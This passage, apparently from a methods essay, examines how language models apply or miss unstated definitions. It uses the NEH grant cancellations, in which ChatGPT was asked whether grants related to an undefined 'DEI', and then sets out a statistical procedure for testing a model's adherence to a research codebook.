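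The Decider is an exception. It read the same text as the other judges, yet one version matched the human scores on ELLIPSE 51.0% of the time, about as often as a human rater did. Its developers had trained it on more than 600,000 examples, including human ratings from another of the seven datasets. It may have learned how raters tend to use such scales, and so got the missing information from training instead of the prompt. But Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain the result, and the text may have contained information that the other judges did not use.

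### Why a better model cannot know an arbitrary convention

Models now follow short, explicit rules in the prompt more reliably, and this is the part of the dependence that has shrunk. Failures remain when there are many rules or steps, but it seems that better training could reduce these further.

Knowing an unstated convention is different, because no amount of capability can distinguish between two users who send the same prompt. Suppose two research teams have identical codebooks and ask about the same march, at which there was a brief scuffle. One team's coders would call it a protest and the other's would not. If the model answers "protest" with probability q, it is right with probability q for the first team and 1 − q for the second. Its average accuracy is

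(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1/2

whatever q is. A more capable model can change q, but this can't change the average.

Real conventions are rarely this arbitrary, so greater capability can help somewhat. If 80% of teams ignore scuffles, a model that has learned this can be right for those teams, but it will then be wrong for the rest, however capable it becomes. Without the definitions, GPT-6-astra did better than DeepSeek V4 Flash on Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies, but it still got 18.2% of the questions wrong.

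A capable model might also notice that something is missing and ask the user, or search for the raters' manual. This would be an improvement and could spare users a lot of work, but the model would succeed because it had obtained more information. To learn a habit that nobody has written down, it would still have to ask somebody or see examples of their decisions.

This conclusion about execution would be wrong if current flagship models still failed at short programs with swapped operators, or if they failed the codebook test proposed earlier even when told that the unusual definitions were intentional. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result would then be a poor guide to how models treat ordinary frameworks.

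The claim about unstated conventions is harder to test. The argument about the two teams holds for any model, so a test can only show how much such conventions matter in practice. Researchers could have people rate a new set of essays, so that no model has seen the scores, and give successive flagship models only the written rubric. If each generation came closer to the raters, models would be inferring real raters' habits from the text, and few conventions would be as arbitrary as the one in the scuffle example. The researchers should also give the same models a few rated essays for each level. If that didn't bring the models closer to the raters, missing information was probably not the main reason for the models' low scores.

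## When an undefined term decides real cases: the humanities grants and other consequential uses

An essay rater's unwritten habit might lower a student's score by one level. When an official relies on a model's default to fill the same sort of gap, someone can lose a year's funding, and that person will rarely see the prompt. One such prompt became public through a lawsuit over research grants in the United States.

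The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump set up that January, cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled in their favour. McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to describe in unusual detail how a model's default entered an official decision.

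### The prompt and what it left out

In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and to identify grantees that had received money to provide or advance DEI programmes, services or activities. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

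Justin Fox, one of two DOGE employees who worked on NEH, then turned to the grants that staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked the same question every time: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a factual answer, shorter than 120 characters, that opened with "Yes." or "No." and then briefly gave a reason. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, has published the evidence, and ACLS (2026) puts the number of descriptions at 1,162. (The Authors Guild speaks of thousands, which seems too high.)

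Fox testified that he hadn't defined DEI for ChatGPT and was unsure how it understood the term. The prompt neither named nor quoted the executive order, so the framework was absent. The prompt also set a different test from the order's. A grant can relate to DEI without paying for a DEI programme, and the words "at all" make the test so broad that almost any project about people might meet it.

The required format made the gap harder to see. An answer such as "Yes, if DEI includes any research on minority history" would have fitted into 120 characters but broken the rule that answers begin with a plain "Yes." or "No."

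ChatGPT didn't always follow the stated rules either. Its answer about a history of the plastics industry ran to nearly 180 characters, and the explanation began with "This description", a phrase that the prompt published by ACLS forbids. McMahon quotes the prompt without the rule against that phrase, so Fox may have used more than one version.

### What ChatGPT flagged

The table lists six of the projects for which ChatGPT answered "Yes", with its reasons in paraphrase.

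| Project | Reason for the "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | Adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
| Digitising old broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts | Shares valuable cultural heritage |
| A medical humanities course at Georgetown University | Improves the well-being of students preparing for health careers |
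| A documentary on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust | Addresses gender-based violence and overlooked histories |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the Civil War | Explores an event that affected Black civil rights |

Whether these answers are wrong depends on the missing definition. McMahon cites Merriam-Webster, which defines DEI as values, policies and practices for treating people fairly within a group and attracting diverse participants. None of the six projects seems to fit that definition. Fox had a much broader idea of DEI, and testified that the Colfax film qualified because it focused on a single race. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman at the time, disagreed with him about that film.

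A definition of DEI could therefore have settled the case of the Colfax film, but it is hard to think of one that covers the Roman laws. McMahon likewise accepted that the Holocaust documentary had some logical connection to themes the administration disfavoured, but found none for the first four projects in the table. Those errors may come more from the phrase "relate at all" than from the missing definition, since a model that looks for any link between a text and a broad term will usually find one.

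McMahon suggests another explanation, that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE was looking for reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but the model sometimes answered "No". It said "Yes" to a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and "No" to a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature.

McMahon treats the two veterans' projects as evidence that the process sorted grants by race, but the two descriptions also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would change only the words "Chinese American" in the first description. Someone could also test McMahon's suggestion by asking whether each project was *unrelated* to DEI, since a model with a general tendency to say yes would often agree to that too.

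### How the answers reached the termination list

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into spreadsheets, with one column for whether a grant was DEI and another for the "DEI Rationale". He combined them with the staff ratings. According to ACLS, he marked "Yes" for every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI, even if their rating was a cautious "low".

When Fox sent the list to McDonald, he did not say where the explanations had come from. McDonald later testified that he hadn't known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed they had no DEI component. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the termination notices under McDonald's name.

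McMahon found that DOGE had identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI and terminated them on that basis alone. That total may include grants that NEH staff had flagged, so it isn't a count of ChatGPT's "Yes" answers. Fox called those answers an "intermediary step", which implies that somebody checked them. But neither he nor the government could identify any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

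A "No" on DEI gave a grant little protection. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. If 1,057 of the cancelled grants carried a DEI label, DOGE must have cancelled roughly 400 without one. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that DOGE had made clear it also wanted to cancel grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

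### What the court decided

McMahon did not rule that the prompt was badly written. She found three violations of law:

- DOGE had cancelled grants because it disfavoured the viewpoints it saw in them, or because it associated them with the Biden administration. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, forbids this.
- It had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants, contrary to the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.
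- Congress had given it no authority over NEH's grants in the first place.

A better prompt would not have fixed any of these problems. Even if DOGE had supplied a precise definition of DEI and ChatGPT had applied it perfectly, DOGE would still have cancelled grants because of their viewpoints and without authority. The government argued that the plaintiffs couldn't sue as a group, because the court would have to examine whether each grant was really DEI. McMahon replied that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", since the label was enough to mark a grant for termination.

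The missing instructions did matter as evidence. Fox, who wrote the prompt, had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI wouldn't discriminate by race, and McMahon found hundreds of explanations based solely on a project's connection with a particular race, sex or other protected trait. But she also relied on Fox's testimony that he agreed with such answers. In those cases, ChatGPT's default seems to have matched what Fox wanted.

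The plaintiffs also claimed that the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious". US courts can overturn an agency's decision on this ground if the agency hasn't considered the relevant facts or explained itself properly. A prompt with an undefined term would matter most to this claim, but McMahon declined to exercise jurisdiction over it. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether such a prompt could ever be an adequate basis for an otherwise lawful decision.

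She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters. The order doesn't require the government to pay out the money immediately (The Spokesman-Review, *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*). On the evening of the ruling, it was not clear whether the government would appeal (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026).

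The plaintiffs had already appealed in August 2025, after McMahon dismissed some of their claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. That appeal is separate from any challenge to this ruling, because the dismissed claims concern the closing of NEH offices and programmes, not the use of ChatGPT. The appeal court had set oral argument for 29 May 2026, as ACLS noted in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

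### What the case cannot show

Nobody at DOGE ran the same descriptions with a definition of DEI, so we can't say how many answers a definition would have changed, or whether it would have prevented the strangest ones. The court's evidence is strong on what officials did with the answers but much weaker on why ChatGPT gave them.

The grant descriptions were another problem. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications or visit the projects' websites, though Cavanaugh considered the descriptions thorough. A paragraph about a museum's "inclusive" whaling exhibit gives a model little evidence about what the money would pay for, so a model could have misjudged the grant even with a precise definition.

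ChatGPT was also only part of the process. Before he met NEH's leaders, Fox had searched the descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He admitted those labels were subjective. A project ChatGPT flagged might have reached the list anyway because of a keyword, a staff rating or DOGE's wish to cancel nearly everything from the Biden years.

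Researchers could make the missing comparison, because the descriptions and answers are public. They could run each description with DEI undefined, with the executive order named, and with the order's wording and a definition of DEI supplied. They should also repeat the original prompt to measure noise. If the definition changed one answer in ten, it would affect about 116 of the 1,162 grants. The original version of ChatGPT may no longer be available, so the results would be better evidence about current models than about what happened in 2025.

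### Controlled evidence from medicine

Clinical scores allow a cleaner comparison than the grants because they have agreed formulas and a right answer for each patient. In Krohn-Grimberghe's main comparison, accuracy was about 30 points higher when the prompt supplied the formula and scoring rules than when it only named the score. Even if other changes to the prompt account for part of that gain, it is large for a decision that might affect someone's treatment.

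That comparison covers the named and stated conditions, but not prompts that leave the framework out altogether, such as one that asks whether the patient's kidneys are working well without mentioning any score. Fox's question was closer to that kind of prompt. A model asked about "DEI" has to choose a meaning for the term as well as a way to apply it, so the medical figures probably understate how much leaving out the framework can affect the answer.

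An agency might not need to give a model much text, since the models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested did better with condensed guidance than with full articles. For the humanities grants, the relevant clause of the executive order and a short definition might have been enough to specify the test.

Both studies scored models on written cases, so they don't measure how often a doctor would have noticed a wrong answer before acting on it. The grants case is a reason not to assume that a person in the process will correct the model.

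A comparable study of public administration could use an eligibility rule for a benefit, such as one that counts a lodger's rent as household income when ordinary usage of that term does not clearly include it. Researchers could give a model the same applications with no rule, with the name of the regulation, and with its text, and compare its answers with those of experienced caseworkers. The applications from people with lodgers would matter most. The researchers should report how many people the model wrongly refused under each prompt as well as its overall accuracy, because wrongly denying someone a benefit usually harms them more than unnecessarily asking them for another document.

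### Who answers for a default

In court, the government argued that there was no real constitutional problem because any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers without meaningful review. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and held that when the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own for constitutional purposes.

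She compared the argument to a lawyer's excuse that a chatbot had invented the citations in a brief. Courts punish the lawyer in such cases, because the lawyer chose to file the brief.

The law firm Feldesman, in *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, calls the ruling an important precedent for the principle that using AI doesn't excuse unconstitutional conduct. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's decision, but the opposite rule would be hard to defend, because an agency could then evade a ban on sorting people by race or opinion by having a model do the sorting.

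Responsibility was relatively easy to assign here, because the people who wrote the prompt also controlled the decision. Suppose instead that a hospital buys a triage tool from a software company, which built it on another company's model. The software company's prompt asks whether a patient's condition is "urgent" without defining the word, and a nurse sees only the answer. If a patient is sent home because of that answer but would have been admitted under the hospital's own protocol, the hospital, the software company and the model's developer could each plausibly be blamed.

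One candidate for blame is whoever wrote the prompt, since they could have prevented the error most easily. Fox could have pasted in the wording of the executive order, and the software company could have asked for the hospital's protocol. But models tend to answer ambiguous questions directly, so a prompt writer who leaves out a definition often gets no warning. Blaming the prompt writer also makes sense only for mistakes in carrying out a legitimate task. Fox's prompt would have been part of an unlawful process however carefully he had written it.

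The case for blaming the developer is that it shapes the default for every user. Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, models should state their assumptions when a user's intent is unclear. That edition came after DOGE's review, but by its standard a bare "Yes" to a question about an undefined political term is a poor answer. It is reasonable to expect a developer to train models to point out when a term is undefined, and to tell customers when an update changes how a model interprets such terms.

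It is less reasonable to expect the developer to know the right definition. OpenAI could not have known what DOGE meant by DEI, and even the officials involved disagreed. A company that chose one meaning of a contested term for every government agency would be making policy without a mandate. An agency applying an order needs the order's intended meaning, unlike a judge who asks a chatbot for a word's ordinary meaning and so wants the default. OpenAI was not a defendant, and McMahon did not rule on its responsibility.

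The third party is the body that uses the answer, and it should be accountable to the person affected. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the plaintiffs, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. She says NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university job to write it, and DOGE cancelled the grant before it began. The government, unlike OpenAI, could have restored her grant. In the triage example, the patient should similarly be able to hold the hospital accountable without first working out which company caused the error. The hospital can then seek compensation from its supplier.

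A developer might have little reason to improve its defaults if the deploying body always paid for the consequences. Contracts could partly address this, for example by making the supplier pay when it changes a model without notice. The agency or hospital would still have to explain and correct its own decisions.

To do that, it needs to know that a model was involved. McDonald didn't know, although his name was on the termination notices. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT. The plaintiffs learned of the prompt only after McMahon ordered the government to produce more documents, and it produced about 3,700. Most people who lose a grant or a benefit can't afford that kind of litigation, so an agency that uses a model should keep the prompt, the model's version and any definitions with the record of each decision,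 and give them to the person affected on request.

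## How to test whether a framework is being applied

An agency that keeps its prompts can show which definitions it gave a model, but not whether the model followed them. Published studies can't show this either, because they tested other models on other frameworks. The agency has to run a test on its own cases, and so does a researcher with a codebook or a school with a marking scheme. In the example below, a researcher wants a model to find protests in news reports. All the numbers are invented.

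### Write down the rules

The codebook needs exclusions, thresholds and a rule for cases that fit two categories. Suppose the researcher uses ACLED's definition, which excludes violence, strikes and groups of fewer than three. She adds a tie-breaking rule that a march counts as violent if its participants turn violent at any point.

In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith distinguish errors of concept, caused by an incomplete definition in the codebook, from errors of application, caused by applying a definition wrongly. Human coders used to expose incomplete definitions early by asking whether strikes count or how many people make a protest, but a model usually just returns a label. They suggest that a complete codebook should cover every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and that two experts working independently and using only the text should agree almost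 perfectly.

Many codebooks would probably fail the second standard. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li discuss a codebook for statements by European leaders after summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had presumably settled many cases by discussion without writing the answers down.

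The researcher therefore has two people label 215 reports separately, using only the codebook. They disagree on 15, which she sets aside. That leaves 200 reports with an agreed label.

### Run the same reports three ways

The researcher runs the reports with prompts that differ only in whether the codebook is absent, named or stated. To find the model's default answers, she runs the prompt without the codebook five times and takes the most common answer to each report. In a single run, the model would get some reports wrong by chance, and it would get many of those right on the next run whatever the prompt contained.

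Suppose the model's default answer differs from the coders' label on 40 reports. These are the reports that can show whether the model is applying the codebook. In 28 of them, the model's default answer is "protest" for an event the codebook excludes, such as a violent march. In the other 12, it is "not a protest" for an event the codebook includes, such as three customers picketing a bakery. The test needs both kinds of report so that a model can't score well by always answering "not a protest".

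She then runs each prompt once more and scores the answers.

| Codebook | Correct on the 160 shared cases | Correct on the 40 discriminating cases | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 158 | 2 | 80% | 5% |
| Named | 156 | 10 | 83% | 25% |
| Stated | 154 | 30 | 92% | 75% |

The model gives the wrong answer in a quarter of the cases where the codebook makes a difference, even though its 92% accuracy would satisfy many researchers. The researcher should sort those ten errors by rule. If eight of them are strikes, the model has trouble with one exclusion, and stating that exclusion more clearly may fix the problem.

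Stating the codebook also made the model get some easy cases wrong. Casanova and colleagues call the share of default errors that a prompt corrects its rescue rate, and the share of correct default answers that it makes wrong its corruption rate. In this example the rescue rate is the same as the adherence, 75%, and the corruption rate is 6 out of 160, or about 4%. A higher corruption rate would suggest that the model is misreading a rule. It might be rejecting peaceful marches because the police attacked them, although ACLED's definition includes such marches.

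The model's stated confidence cannot replace this test. When Casanova and colleagues gave models a definition from the wrong dataset, the models changed their labels but reported no less confidence in them.

Another check is to delete one rule from the codebook, such as the exclusion of violence, and see whether the answers that depend on it change. This test is less drastic than swapping definitions between labels, because somebody might really use the edited codebook.

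Someone with a single case can do something similar by changing the fact the rule depends on. A teacher whose rubric caps the mark for an essay without sources could delete the sources from a good essay and see whether the model gives it a lower mark.

### Allow for the small number of cases

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of cases. For 30 correct out of 40, it gives 62% to 88%.

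In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using this formula, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, because it usually understates the uncertainty. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. For a perfect score, such as 40 out of 40, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

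They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the free software library SciPy can calculate in a line or two of code. The Wilson interval is 60% to 86% for 30 out of 40, and 91% to 100% for 40 out of 40. The researcher's result of 30 out of 40 is therefore compatible with a model that ignores the codebook in anywhere from a seventh to two fifths of the cases where it matters.

The Wilson interval for accuracy on all 200 reports is narrower, at 87% to 95%, but the 160 shared cases carry almost no information about whether the model uses the codebook.

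To measure an adherence of 75% to within 5 points either way, she would need about 290 discriminating cases. If one report in five is discriminating, she would have to label about 1,450 reports to find them. She could label fewer by searching for reports that are likely to be discriminating, such as those that mention strikes or clashes. She can measure adherence on such a sample, but the model's overall accuracy on it will be lower than on ordinary news.

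The cases should also be about different events. If 15 of the 40 reports describe the same riot, the model will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong, so these intervals understate the true uncertainty.

### Reword the prompt

The researcher next needs several versions of the stated prompt that differ in wording but keep every threshold and exclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to write such versions until each task had at least five, instructing it to preserve the exact task and add no information.

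People should still check that the versions mean the same thing. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had annotators rate whether pairs of prompts required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. In one pair, the original prompt uses the criterion "understandable" and the paraphrase uses "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal answer could meet the first criterion but not the second.

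Subasic and colleagues also ran identical prompts five times to measure noise and gave the same rewordings to ten human annotators, which makes their results easier to interpret. On the same scale, where 0 is chance, agreement was 0.89 for models with identical prompts and 0.80 for people with reworded ones. For models with reworded prompts, it averaged 0.40 across the tasks and models they list, although the paper also gives a figure of 0.24. The design is worth copying, although most of the five models were a generation or more behind the current ones.

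In the protest example, suppose two runs of the same prompt agree on 38 of the 40 discriminating cases, while pairs of reworded prompts agree on 34 on average. Noise then accounts for 2 of the 6 disagreements and wording for about 4, or 10 percentage points. Comparing prompts in pairs is fairer than counting every case on which any version gives a different answer, because that count can only grow as the researcher adds versions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) calls that count the non-determinism rate.

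Even careful rewording of a prompt can change many labels. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rates how exposed work tasks are to automation. GPT-5.4 reworded the paper's prompt in three ways, keeping the numerical thresholds and rules, and the new labels matched the originals on 84.3% to 88.7% of 1,000 tasks. Some of the differences in labels may be noise.

The order of the entries is worth varying too. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the categories in their fuller codebook, 21.2% of the models' predictions changed. Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because it only moved from 0.619 to 0.625.

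The researcher should report adherence for every version of the prompt. If she picks the version with the best score, she has to test it on new reports, because part of its lead will be due to chance.

### Repeat the test after every update

A new version of a model can lose behaviour that the old one had, so the researcher should save the reports, labels, prompts and settings and repeat the test after each update. She should also keep the test reports off the public web, because a later model might learn the answers from them in training.

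A small change in the score is weak evidence that an update made the model worse. Suppose the new model gets 27 of the 40 discriminating cases right, down from 30, because five answers went from right to wrong and two went from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time. The tester would need more cases before blaming the update, and if all five new errors involve strikes, she should start by collecting more reports of strikes.

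### Why a more accurate model does not repair an incomplete codebook

Adherence measures only how correctly a model applies a framework. A model can follow an incomplete codebook perfectly and still produce data that lead to a false conclusion.

Halterman and Keith demonstrated this with simulated data. They generated 10,000 documents describing peaceful protests and violent events. A peaceful protest raised a later outcome, such as the vote against the government, by 1 unit, and a violent event lowered it by 5. One codebook excluded violent events from "protest". The other did not mention violence, so anyone who followed it counted violent events as protests. For each codebook, they simulated 1,000 labels from experts who always apply the codebook correctly and 10,000 labels from a model that makes random errors. They then estimated the effect of protests with a method that uses the experts'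 labels to correct for the model's errors, and repeated all this 250 times.

The estimates were reportedly unbiased with the complete codebook, and a more accurate model made them less scattered. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates remained biased even as the model's error rate approached zero.

The simulation's settings explain why. They imply about 1,445 peaceful protests and 500 violent events among the 10,000 documents. Under the incomplete codebook, all 1,945 count as protests, and their average effect is

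(1,445 × 1 + 500 × (−5)) / 1,945 ≈ −0.54

Protests that raise the vote against the government now seem to lower it. Making the model more accurate only moves the result closer to −0.54, because "accurate" here means agreeing with experts who used the same codebook.

The statistical correction fails for the same reason. To estimate the share of documents that report a protest, one such method calculates

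corrected share = model's share in all documents − (model's share − experts' share in the hand-labelled sample)

If the model always agrees with the experts, the bracketed term is zero and the estimate is about 19.5%, but the true share of peaceful protests is about 14.5%.

The size of the bias depends on numbers that Halterman and Keith chose. If violent and peaceful events had the same effect on the vote, the missing exclusion would inflate the count of protests without distorting the estimated effect. But researchers seldom know in advance which omissions are harmless.

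### Find out whether the model or the codebook is at fault

When a model disagrees with the human label, the fault may lie in the model, the codebook or the label. To find out which, Tai and Li start with the categories on which the model does worst and identify the categories it confuses them with. For each confusion, someone reads five to ten of the affected documents alongside the codebook. If the document clearly supports the human label, the model made an error. If it clearly supports the model's answer, or if similar documents have different labels, the labels are suspect. If the codebook is vague or contradicts itself, someone should clarify it. If the case needs a rule that doesn't exist yet, subject experts have to decide on one.

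Tai and Li revised only text that was vague or contradictory. They tried this with Llama-3.3-70B on the codebooks for political violence in Pakistan and leaders' statements, then repeated the analysis with Gemma-4-31B.

The two models often made the same mistakes on Pakistan. Of 50 documents that the coders had labelled "other", Llama labelled 15 as assassinations and Gemma labelled 9. All 9 of Gemma's were among Llama's 15, whereas unrelated errors would have overlapped on about 3. Shared errors suggest a shared cause, but that could be the codebook, the human labels or the familiar meaning of "assassination", so the overlap alone doesn't prove that the codebook is at fault.

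Reading the documents revealed a fault in the codebook. It defined assassination as a deliberate, targeted killing, but a clarification applied the label to any body found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. "Other" was mainly a category for whatever didn't fit elsewhere. In the revised version, an unexplained body counts as an assassination only if the report indicates that someone singled out the victim. Otherwise it belongs in "other", which now has its own conditions.

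The codebook for leaders' statements contradicted itself on statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something. One passage classed them as merely descriptive, while another allowed them to count as claiming credit. Tai and Li added that they are descriptive only if they credit nobody in particular.

The table gives Llama's F1 scores on documents that had played no part in the revisions.

| Codebook | Category | Before | After |
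|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Other | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| Pakistan | Riot (entry not edited) | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| Pakistan | Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Pakistan | Average of all 12 | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| Leaders' statements | Sharing credit | 0.589 | 0.653 |
| Leaders' statements | Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 |
| Leaders' statements | Average of all 4 | 0.651 | 0.679 |

The revisions helped most where Tai and Li had targeted them, but they made some results worse. The model found 59% of the descriptive statements, down from 67%. On Pakistan, it found 26% of government attacks on civilians, down from 33%, which helps to explain why the overall average hardly changed.

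Tai and Li chose not to revise the codebook's entry on attacks on civilians because the human labels were inconsistent. The coders had labelled a report of police destroying four militant hideouts as an attack on civilians, but a report of helicopters destroying three as an attack on combatants. No rewording of the codebook could reproduce both labels.

A revision can also help one model and harm another. The changes to the Pakistan codebook helped Gemma too, but the change to the leaders' statements did not improve its average. Tai and Li then wrote a further clarification to fix Gemma's errors on shared credit, which raised Gemma's score for that category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's overall average by 0.035. A researcher should therefore test a revision on the model that will do the labelling.

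A revision also needs testing on enough new documents. Tai and Li estimate that it must correct about eight documents in a category, without introducing new errors, for the gain to be distinguishable from chance. If the error affects 8% of the category, the test needs about 100 documents from that category.

A higher score shows only that the model now reproduces the human labels more often. The researcher would have to get new coders to apply both versions to find out whether the new wording is clearer, and ask people who study assassinations whether the wording describes them correctly.

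### What a good score leaves open

Each clarification makes the codebook longer, and a long codebook can contradict itself, as the leaders' statements show. According to Halterman and Keith, extra detail reduces errors of concept, but models make more errors of application with long texts. A clarification that doesn't improve results on new documents may not be worth keeping, unless the codebook would be incomplete without it.

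The researcher's 75% also applies only to reports on which her coders agreed. The 15 she set aside have no agreed answer, so she can't measure adherence on them, but she can check whether the model flags them as cases the codebook doesn't decide. If the coders disagree because they hold different views of what a protest is, more careful wording won't produce agreement, and she will have to choose a definition and defend it.

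Rare rules are the hardest to test. If a rule affects 1% of reports, a random sample of 200 will contain about two cases on average. The researcher can write a few reports for each rare rule, but invented reports tend to be tidier than real ones. The sample also can't represent news from a country or year that she didn't include. If someone could lose a grant or a benefit because of a wrong label, a person should read every case that depends on a rule the test barely covered.
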